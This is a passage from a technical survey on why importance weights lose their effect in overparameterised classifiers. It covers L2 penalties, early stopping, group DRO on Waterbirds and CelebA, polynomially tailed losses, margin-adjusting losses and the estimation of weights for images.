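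The model matches the order of learning in the experiment, but not every detail. The MNIST run used weights of one over the class frequency, without the square root. By the model's formula, those weights should make the network separate the two rare digits about three times sooner than the two common ones, but the digits came out roughly balanced. The difference may arise because the experiment used cross-entropy and Adam, which the model doesn't include. The model also covers only the training images, so it can't predict how well an early-stopped network does on new ones.

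Xu and colleagues' bound on the test error gives a reason to expect some benefit on new data. The bound adds two terms. The first is the share of training examples whose margin, relative to the size of the parameters, falls below a threshold, with each example counted according to how common it is in the test distribution. The second shrinks as the threshold rises. Importance weights that match the test distribution lower the first term by pushing the boundary away from the examples that count most. But stopping early or adding a strong penalty also changes the margins, so Xu and colleagues warn that the weights can have a large effect on the model without improving its test accuracy.

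### An L2 penalty on the two points

With a penalty, the weights' effect lasts however long training goes on. The two training points from the previous section, with weights of 8 and 1, show how much of it survives. The penalised loss is

$$L = 8e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$$

In terms of the two margins, $m_+=a+b$ and $m_-=a-b$, the penalty equals $\frac{\lambda}{4}(m_+^2+m_-^2)$. The loss therefore splits into one separate problem per point: minimise $w e^{-m} + \frac{\lambda}{4}m^2$, where $w$ is the point's weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives

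$$m\,e^{m} = \frac{2w}{\lambda}$$

which has one finite solution for each point, and the boundary is again at $-(m_+-m_-)/(m_++m_-)$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Margin of the + point | Margin of the − point | Boundary | Weighted training loss, as a share of its value at $a=b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.63 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 2.21 | −0.26 | 3.3% |
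| 0.001 | 7.65 | 5.84 | −0.13 | 0.075% |
| 0.000001 | 13.95 | 12.02 | −0.07 | 0.00014% |

With a very strong penalty, the margins are nearly proportional to the weights, and the boundary approaches $-7/9 \approx -0.78$. With a very weak penalty, both margins are large and a weight of 8 adds at most $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ to one of them, so the boundary approaches 0, the max-margin position. The weights have a large effect only when the penalty noticeably worsens the training fit.

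A penalty has much the same effect as early stopping here. Without a penalty, the boundary passes through −0.26 at about $t=8.5$ and −0.13 at about $t=400$, the same positions that $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$ give. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that earlier theory had found penalties and early stopping comparable in linear regression too.

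Dropout did not preserve the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's networks. Xu and colleagues point out that it does not stop the parameters from growing without limit.

### How strong does the penalty have to be?

Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the table for very wide networks trained with the squared loss and a penalty on the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. If the training loss ends up below $\epsilon$, the outputs of the weighted, penalised network and the unweighted, unpenalised one differ by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ on any test input. Cutting the training loss by a factor of 100 therefore cuts this bound by a factor of 10.

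For a linear model with more features than examples, the span argument from the previous section still applies, because the penalty only pulls the parameters towards their initial values and so keeps them in the span of the training inputs. If the predictions on the training examples are within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the labels, the parameters must also be within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the solution that unweighted training reaches. The same holds approximately for very wide networks.

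Zhai and colleagues repeated their test on six images of digits, this time adding a regularisation penalty. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the training loss still went to zero, and unweighted training, importance weighting and group distributionally robust optimisation all reached the same parameters. At a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different parameters.

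With the logistic loss, the guarantee is much weaker. If the training loss is below $\epsilon$, the penalised network agrees with the max-margin classifier of the linear approximation on every input where that classifier's margin exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log(1/2\epsilon)}$. Lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks this threshold by only about a third. The importance weights can therefore still influence predictions near the boundary when the training loss is very small. In the two-point table, the boundary is still at −0.13 when the loss has fallen by a factor of more than 1,000.

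Both theorems give only an upper limit on the difference. They show that a penalty too weak to hurt the training fit cannot help much, but they don't show that a strong one will improve the model.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The best-known evidence that a strong penalty helps comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They made one of their data sets, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, which is an ocean or lake for waterbirds and a forest for landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird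 appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a network that classifies birds by the background gets half of the images wrong.

In CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs from the first section, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender corresponds to the background. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so a network can do well on average by rarely classifying a man as blond.

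Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for the parameters that minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. It is importance weighting with weights that follow the current losses instead of a known test distribution.

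They started from ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and trained it further in three ways. In the first, they used the usual L2 penalty of 0.0001 and trained until the network fitted every image. In the second, they raised the penalty to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In the third, they kept the usual penalty but stopped after one epoch. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

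| Data set and regularisation | Training, unweighted | Training, group DRO | Test, unweighted | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weak penalty | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, weak penalty | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
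| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation made the unweighted networks worse on the rare groups. A network that can no longer fit every example has to make some errors, and unweighted training makes them where they raise the average loss least, on the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO shifts the errors to other examples and lowers average test accuracy by at most about three points. As in the linear models of the 2000s, the weights then determine which errors to accept.

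The Waterbirds row with the weak penalty doesn't fit this account. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but the one trained with group DRO was 17 points better on the worst test group. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, which is true on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. Byrd and Lipton found that a residual network with batch normalisation kept the effect of importance weighting after 1,000 epochs. That effect is unexplained, but it may also occur here because ResNet50 uses batch normalisation.

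The effect of a penalty alone also depends on its strength and on the data. *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports that unweighted training with an L2 penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested ordinary importance weighting, with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size. They did this by drawing examples from each group equally often, which has the same effect on average. They tried three penalty strengths and stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 63.7% without weights to 88.0% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Regularised importance weighting achieved most of group DRO's gain, even though it was designed for a test set with equal groups and not for the worst group.

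Importance weighting failed on their third data set, MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", and the rarest group is 1,521 sentence pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions. Importance weighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, below the 66.4% of unweighted training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. They prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for linear models, some fixed weights always give the same result as group DRO. They also construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights do. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI either, and the gain came from stopping after three epochs.

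Even under the strong penalty, small groups generalised worse. With group DRO on Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest group (56 images) and by 1.0 for the largest (3,498). Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ tuned on validation data, made training favour the small groups further and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. This correction compensates for small groups being easier to memorise and does not depend on the test proportions.

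### Hidden settings of the weight

In the weighting identity, a weight of 8 means that this kind of example is eight times as common in use as in the training data. With a penalty or a stopping time, a given weight no longer has a fixed effect. On the two points, a weight of 8 with $\lambda=0.1$ puts the boundary at −0.26, but with $\lambda=0.001$ the same boundary requires a weight of about 100. Changing the penalty for an unrelated reason, such as to improve average accuracy, therefore also changes how strongly the weights correct for the shift. Byrd and Lipton raised this objection in 2019, and the later experiments confirm that it matters in practice.

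In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much group weighting depends on early stopping and regularisation. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and tried 50 combinations of settings per method and data set. They weighted the groups by sampling examples at adjusted rates. Without early stopping and with only a weak L2 penalty, the average worst-group accuracy of this method fell by 12 points from its best of 78.4%. Subsampling the groups to equal size lost only 1.5 points from its best of 78.8%. The best weighted run on Waterbirds used an L2 penalty of 1 and stopped at epoch 3 of a possible 360.

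Idrissi and colleagues point out that such a short run is close to subsampling. In three epochs, a sampler that draws equally from the four Waterbirds groups makes about 3,600 draws from each. By their formula, those draws would include only about 64% of the 3,498 landbirds on land, but each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 64 times.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the classes instead of the groups and trained without early stopping, using about three times the standard number of steps on CelebA. On CelebA and the toxic comments, giving the rarer class more weight raised worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain later disappeared, leaving accuracy no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting to the few rare-group examples that carry large weights. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the decline.

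No theory yet derives the right penalty or stopping time from the importance weights. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* proves that, when the model family contains the truth, early-stopped gradient descent converges to the best possible predictions as the data grow, but only with a stopping time chosen by an oracle. Practitioners have to search, and the available guidance is mostly about what to measure while searching:

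- **Use the target metric, if the validation data allow it.** When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, group weighting lost 17 points. Their method therefore needs group labels on the validation set, even when training does not use them.
- **Without group labels, use the accuracy of the worst class.** LaBonte and colleagues found that it picked the same balancing method as worst-group accuracy on all three data sets where they compared them.
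- **With little validation data, use the overall loss.** *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for the worst group worked with 26,000 training points but could backfire with 260, because the loss of a small group is a noisy criterion. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by building a balanced validation set, and they warn that tuning would be harder on a skewed one.
- **Try subsampling first.** Idrissi and colleagues recommend this because it is fast and depends little on the penalty. It can still do harm when it balances only the classes. On Waterbirds it throws away landbirds, including many of the 184 on water, and LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall.

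*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) automates the search by adjusting the settings during training to lower the worst-group validation loss. Its experiments suggest that the group labels can be partly guessed, because validation accuracy fell much less than the accuracy of the guesses.

Advice on penalties is mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a tuned L2 penalty changed fairness measures by less than 0.5% in most cases compared with no penalty, and suggests spending less effort on tuning it. Sagawa and colleagues needed penalties 1,000 and 10,000 times the usual one to see their gains, so a search limited to ordinary values would probably miss those gains.

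Practitioners often tune the weights as well. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that a common weight is one over the class frequency raised to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by trial, and that several groups settled on one half. Shimodaira also raised his weights to a power between 0 and 1 to reduce variance. In deep networks, the power, the penalty and the stopping time all shift the same decision boundary, and practitioners tune them together.

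## Can a different loss function make weights count again?

In the two-point example, the effect of a weight of 8 faded under the exponential loss because the weight only shifts one margin by a constant. Under a loss of $1/m$, the weight rescales the margin, since $8/m = 1/(m/8)$, and a change of scale matters as much at a margin of 1,000 as at a margin of 1.

Wang and colleagues built a method on this observation. They attribute the failure of weighting to the exponential tail of the usual losses rather than to overparameterisation. This is right for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, but the tail does not explain every failure. Zhai and colleagues proved that weights also lose their effect under the squared loss, which has no exponential tail. And a model with too few parameters to fit every example keeps responding to its weights even under cross-entropy. Weighting therefore fails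 when the model can fit every example and the loss leads training to an endpoint that does not depend on the weights.

### Polynomially tailed losses

The proposed loss has two pieces:

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{(m-\beta+1)^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha>0$ sets how fast the tail falls, and $\beta$ sets where it starts. The left piece can be any decreasing function that joins the tail smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. Wang and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and a rescaled logistic loss on the left in their experiments, so with $\alpha=1$ the loss is $1/m$ for margins $m$ above 1.

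For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that gradient descent with small enough steps tends to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i}{m_i(\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the parameters that classify every training example correctly. The starting point, $\beta$ and the left piece all drop out, because every margin eventually reaches the tail. The weights stay in. Doubling all the parameters divides every example's loss by the same factor, $2^\alpha$, so the examples keep their relative influence as the parameters grow. Under an exponential loss, the smallest margins would take over.

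On the two points, with $\alpha=1$, the limit minimises $8/m_+ + 1/m_-$ for parameters of a fixed length, so $m_+^2+m_-^2$ is fixed. At the minimum, $m_+^3 = 8\,m_-^3$, so $m_+ = 2m_-$ and the boundary is at $-(2-1)/(2+1) = -\tfrac13$. Starting from margins of 1, gradient flow gives $m_+=(1+48t)^{1/3}$ and $m_-=(1+6t)^{1/3}$, so the boundary is at −0.31 at $t=1$ and stays at −0.33 from $t=10$ onwards.

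For other tails, the ratio of the margins is $w^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. With $\alpha=4$, a weight of 8 gives a ratio of 1.41 and a boundary at −0.17. As $\alpha$ grows, the boundary approaches the max-margin position. The weight's effect is now permanent, but its size still depends on $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the test distribution.

### Why the weights should be cubed

Even if a weight's effect lasts through training, the weight may be too small to balance the classes. Suppose the 90 examples of class A and 10 of class B have so many features that any two training inputs are nearly at right angles. The parameters are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient, so each example's margin depends almost entirely on that coefficient. The two-point calculation then still applies, and with $\alpha=1$ an example's coefficient is proportional to the cube root of its weight.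 If the A examples have a weight of 1 and the B examples have the classical weight of 9, the A coefficients total 90 and the B coefficients total $10\times 9^{1/3}\approx 21$, in units of one A coefficient. The B examples would need a weight of $9^3=729$ to match the A total.

Wang and colleagues prove this rule for any imbalance ratio $\tau$, the number of common examples per rare one. If the rare class has a weight between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, the error on a balanced test set is at most

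$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{d}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of features, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ the distance of each class centre from the origin, and $c$ a constant. The theorem assumes the following:

- The classifier is linear, has no intercept, and has reached the limit of training with $\alpha=1$.
- Each class is a cluster around its own centre. The two centres are at right angles and equally far from the origin, and the noise has light tails.
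- $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$, and $d$ is at least of order $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$.

The last line requires at least 4.6 million features for 100 examples, even if the unspecified constants equal 1. Wang and colleagues' simulation has 100 examples, a million features and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2\approx 1{,}030$, so it does not meet the conditions. Weights of $\tau^3$ still gave the lowest error at every imbalance level they tried, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

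They also prove a lower bound on the error of the max-margin classifier, which cross-entropy reaches under any weights. If the noise is Gaussian and the imbalance $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n}\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sqrt{d}$, the classifier's error on the balanced test set is at least 1/8. The rare class makes up half of that test set, so this corresponds to misclassifying a quarter of the rare class. For milder imbalance, the bound can be much lower.

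Because a weight of 729 is not the density ratio, the weighted average is no longer unbiased, and unbiasedness was the original reason for weighting. The exponent also depends on $\alpha$. It is 3 for $\alpha=1$ and, by the same calculation, would be 4 for $\alpha=2$.

### Cats, dogs and celebrities

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on two image tasks. They trained networks without regularisation, continuing after they reached 100% training accuracy, and used ten random seeds per setting. The first task was Byrd and Lipton's task of telling cats from dogs, with the same convolutional network but 5,000 cats and only 500 dogs. They trained on 80% of these images and tested on 1,000 of each animal. The second task was classifying hair colour in a 2% sample of CelebA, where the four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 training images and 180 test images each.

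They tried no weights, classical weights, and classical weights raised to a power. The power was 3/2 for the animals and 2 for the faces, the largest values at which training remained stable, so neither reached the cube that the theorem recommends. Average test accuracies, in per cent, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.9:

| Weights and stopping | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial |
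|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, perfect fit | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Classical, perfect fit | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Raised to a power, perfect fit | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Classical, early stopping | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Raised to a power, early stopping | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

The first three rows support the theory. Weights didn't help networks trained to a perfect fit with cross-entropy, while stronger weights steadily helped those trained with the polynomial loss. But without weights, the polynomial loss performed worse than cross-entropy. On the animals, it needed the classical weights just to match unweighted cross-entropy.

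The last two rows are less favourable to the new loss. Cross-entropy with classical weights and early stopping scored 84.9% on the faces, above every network trained to a perfect fit, and came within a percentage point of the best of those networks on the animals. The polynomial loss makes weights effective for networks that fit all their training data, but early stopping often makes them at least as effective.

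The reported gain depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues reported a gain of 2 to 3% in the abstract of a 2021 workshop version and up to 9% in the later version. The larger figure matches the result on the animal images, where weighted cross-entropy scored 57.8% and the polynomial loss, with both $\alpha$ and the power of the weights tuned, scored 67.3%.

### Changing the margins by class

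Other researchers kept cross-entropy and built larger margins for rare classes into it. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from a bound on the balanced test error of two classes that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the smallest margin in class $j$ and $n_j$ its number of examples. Shifting the boundary moves margin from one class to the other without changing the sum $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$. The bound is then lowest when each $\gamma_j$ is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. For 90 and 10 examples, the rare class should get a margin 1.73 times as large. Their loss, LDAM, subtracts a constant proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$ from the score of the correct class before computing cross-entropy.

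Logit adjustment (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020, *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*) has a simpler justification. Under label shift to a balanced test set, the correct probability of a class is proportional to its probability under the training distribution divided by its training frequency. A network's scores are on a log scale, so the correction subtracts the logarithm of the frequency from each class's score. With 90 A's and 10 B's, this raises B's score by $\log 9\approx 2.2$ relative to A's. One can apply the correction to a trained network, or build the offset into the loss so that the network learns to compensate for it.

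With two classes, cross-entropy with an offset $\iota$ is $\log(1+e^{\iota-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. When $m$ is large, this is close to $e^{\iota}e^{-m}$, which is the loss of an example with weight $e^{\iota}$. The effect of the offset therefore fades in the same way as that of a weight. LDAM partly avoids this because Cao and colleagues rescale the last layer's inputs and parameters to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded, and use a substantial L2 penalty.

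Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined the available adjustments in one formula, the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

$$\ell(m) = w\,\log\left(1+e^{\iota-\Delta m}\right)$$

with a separate weight $w$, offset $\iota$ and multiplier $\Delta$ for each class. They prove that, for a linear classifier on separable data, the minimiser of this loss under a limit on the parameters' length tends, as the limit is relaxed, to the solution of

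$$\min_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\ge\delta \text{ for rare examples},\quad m_i\ge 1 \text{ for common ones}$$

where $\delta$ is the common class's multiplier divided by the rare class's. This is the cost-sensitive support vector machine. The weights and offsets have no influence on it. The multipliers do, because $e^{-\Delta m}$ treats a margin of 10 as a margin of $10\Delta$, and this rescaling is as permanent as the one a weight produces under the $1/m$ loss.

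On the two points, a multiplier of ½ for the + point makes its margin twice the other's in the limit, so the boundary again tends to −1/3. With the exponential loss and training from zero, the boundary moves as follows:

| Time $t$ | Weight of 8 | Multiplier of ½ | Multiplier of ½ and weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | +0.15 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| 1,000 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.33 |
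| 1,000,000 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

At first, the multiplier moves the boundary towards the point it should protect. When all margins are zero, the pull of an example is proportional to $\Delta$, so a multiplier of ½ halves it. Kini and colleagues point this out and use offsets to counter it early in training. In the table, the weight of 4 also counters it. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) raises a related concern about data with extremely few rare examples. Those examples often have negative margins, in which case a multiplier below 1 makes their loss smaller.

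Kini and colleagues saw both phases in deep networks. They trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. After 200 epochs, a network trained with multipliers alone had fitted only about 93% of its training images, compared with about 97% for a network trained with both multipliers and offsets. After 300 epochs, the two networks had nearly the same balanced accuracy. On Waterbirds after 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with plain cross-entropy, 70.1% with offsets, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both, which is the order the theorem predicts. However, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on the same data with ordinary weights, a tuned L2 penalty and early stopping.

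*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach beyond linear models. It proves that homogeneous networks trained with group multipliers tend towards points that satisfy the first-order conditions of a problem with unequal margins. As with ordinary cross-entropy, those points need not be optimal. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, multipliers on the last layer's parameters raised the accuracy of the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2%, and the average from 67.5% to 76.7%. Multipliers on the features going into that layer raised the worst class to only 25.9%.

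Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, training every network to a perfect fit and tuning every method on the same validation set. On cats and dogs:

| Method | Test accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, classical weights | 57.8% | 0.4 |
| Subsampling the cats | 58.5% | 1.4 |
| LDAM | 58.7% | 1.6 |
| Multipliers only | 60.2% | 1.6 |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 66.9% | 2.1 |
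| Polynomial loss, weights cubed, $\alpha=2$ | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Vector scaling | 69.3% | 0.9 |

Vector scaling scored only 58.6% with a search around the range its inventors had suggested, and a wider search raised its score by more than ten points. The other tuned methods, including the polynomial loss, may have similar room to improve, because the best setting for each had at least one value at the edge of the range searched. Searching further could therefore change the ranking.

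Logit adjustment did well here even though its offsets should fade. One likely reason is that the pull of an example under $\log(1+e^{\iota-m})$ never exceeds 1, whereas the equivalent weight, $e^\iota$, multiplies the pull from the first step. An offset can therefore be very large without making training unstable, and a large offset takes a very long time to fade.

On the face dataset, the polynomial loss and vector scaling had similar average accuracy (82.4% and 82.6%) and similar worst-group accuracy (53.3% and 51.3%). Subsampling did as well on average and reached 72.1% on the worst group, though with a standard error of 8.6 points. Combining the polynomial loss with group DRO gave the highest average accuracy, 86.7%. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 60.4% for group DRO with cross-entropy.

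### How much larger should the rare class's margin be?

The theories disagree widely on the best margin ratio between the classes. For 90 and 10 examples, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 1.73. Lu and colleagues minimise a different bound, on the worst class's error, and get 3, the square root of the imbalance. The square root was also about the best choice in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Wang and colleagues' cubed weights produce a ratio of 9, the full imbalance. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) describes a trade-off behind all such choices, in which larger required margins improve one term of its error bound but are harder for the classifier to achieve. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) optimises the ratio for balanced error on separable data.

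*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) supports setting the ratio of the margins to the full imbalance ratio, in a model with two groups and a misleading feature, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Its upper and lower bounds on the error match up to constants. When the misleading feature is as strong as the true one, each group's error falls exponentially in a quantity that depends on the margins. With 190 common and 10 rare examples, this quantity is proportional to 180.5 for the common group and 0.5 for the rare one if the margins are equal. If the rare group's margin is 19 times as large, it is 9.5 for both, which greatly reduces the rare group's error but greatly increases the common group's. In the paper's simulation with these group sizes, the worst-group error fell until the margin ratio reached 19, after which the common group had the higher error.

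They need weaker assumptions than Wang and colleagues, requiring on the order of $n^2\log n$ features instead of $n^3\log n$. An L2 penalty changes only the constants in their bounds, although it lowered the error in simulations. The bounds don't show whether adjusting margins is better than subsampling. Cutting the common group to 10 examples would make the quantity 5 for both groups, and the unspecified constants could account for a factor of two.

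*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) can tell them apart because it derives error rates without unknown constants, for Gaussian clusters in a very large number of dimensions. The formulas depend on the class sizes and a signal strength for each class. The table below gives the error rates for classes of 90 and 10 examples, a signal strength of 0.5 for both, and no intercept. The rows for the $1/m$ loss apply the cube-root rule to the same model.

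| Training | Error on A (90 examples) | Error on B (10 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any weights | under 0.1% | 31% |
| $1/m$ loss, weight of 9 on B | under 0.1% | 18% |
| Subsampling to 10 and 10, cross-entropy | 13% | 13% |
| $1/m$ loss with weight of 729, or margin ratio of 9 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Cross-entropy, then the best shift of the boundary | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The last row is a version of logit adjustment applied after training, and it beats every change to the loss. The max-margin classifier gives A examples an average score proportional to 90 and B examples one proportional to −10. It separates the classes well, but its threshold is at 0 when it should be at 40. Mor and Carmon prove that with equal signal strengths, shifting the threshold is always at least as good as adjusting the margins. When the rare classes have the stronger signal, adjusting the margins can be better.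 If the classifier also learns an intercept, the right shift in this model is proportional to the class size, while practitioners usually use the logarithm of the class size.

They also found that multiplying each class's score by its own constant can fail badly under strong imbalance when there are three or more classes, and has no effect on the limit when there are exactly two class scores. If Wang and colleagues used the version with two scores, the lack of effect would explain why multipliers alone did no better than plain cross-entropy on cats and dogs. Changing each example's margin according to its true class, as the cost-sensitive support vector machine does, avoids both problems.

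Most of these predictions held in tests on imbalanced CIFAR-10 with a kernel classifier, but they held only partly when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Multiplying each class's score did about as well as adjusting the margins, though it was more sensitive to tuning. Their theoretical shift beat the logarithmic one on only one of three class subsets.

Weights also need to exceed the density ratio in models that can't quite fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study retraining only the last layer of a network, where the number of parameters $d$ is often smaller than the number of examples $n$ but not by much. For Gaussian classes and the squared loss, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

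$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{d/n}{2\pi_+-d/n}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and common class. For a 90-to-10 split, this is 9 when the examples vastly outnumber the parameters, 11.7 when $d/n=0.05$ and 17 when $d/n=0.1$. From $d/n=0.2$ onwards, no finite weight equalises the errors.

### Which of these losses do people use?

Logit adjustment has become the most widely used of the newer losses. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) attributes its wide use to its theoretical optimality and simple form. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used it in a competition where the most common snake species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. Zhao and Thrampoulidis still describe weights as a useful complement to the newer losses, because they speed up early training.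 Cao and colleagues had earlier found that weights work better late in training, because networks weighted from the start learned worse features. They therefore added weights only when they lowered the learning rate.

Polynomially tailed losses have had much less follow-up. Lu and colleagues knew of them but kept cross-entropy because it is the most widely used loss. They also described the focal loss, which reduces the loss of well-classified examples, as having a polynomial tail, but Mor and Carmon note that its tail is exponential. The three leading approaches that Mor and Carmon compared in 2025 all modify cross-entropy. Stromberg and colleagues list only subsampling and the cost-sensitive support vector machine as working for highly overparameterised models that separate the data.

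Wang and colleagues' results suggest some reasons. Their loss is worse than cross-entropy without weights, and it adds two settings to tune, the tail exponent and the power to which the weights are raised. It also needs extreme weights. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, cubing the ratio gives a weight of a million, and a single rare example with that weight would dominate any batch it appears in. Post-hoc logit adjustment needs no retraining. The main advantage of the polynomial loss is that weights still have an effect after the model fits the training data perfectly, which matters little to anyone who would stop training before then.

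## Can good weights be estimated for images and other complex data?

Byrd and Lipton set their importance weights by hand, but in most applications the true weights are unknown and must be estimated. In 2020 Fang and colleagues attributed the failure of importance weighting in deep learning to this estimation step. They argued that the classical estimators give poor weights for images, and that a network trained with poor weights cannot adapt to the test distribution.

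### Why raw images are hard to weight

They first note that in the most general kind of shift, where inputs and labels may both change, the weight $w(x,y)$ depends on both the image and its label. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a classifier takes 3,072 inputs and the weight function takes at least 3,073. If it takes a deep network to classify the images, there is no reason to expect that a simpler model can estimate the weights.

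Good weights are hard to estimate for raw images with kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs under a kernel. A Gaussian kernel compares raw images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of the same dog, one shifted slightly to the left, can come out as less similar than photographs of a dog and a truck with the same background.

Fang and colleagues see three obstacles to estimating the weights with a deep network. Kernel mean matching has no model that a network could replace, because it assigns a weight directly to each training example. KLIEP and least-squares importance fitting do have a model, but they require the weights to average 1 over the whole training set, which is awkward when each training step uses only a small batch. And the most powerful networks are designed for classification and are hard to train on these objectives.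 These are practical difficulties, and a method described later in this section does train a network to produce weights.

### The circular dependency

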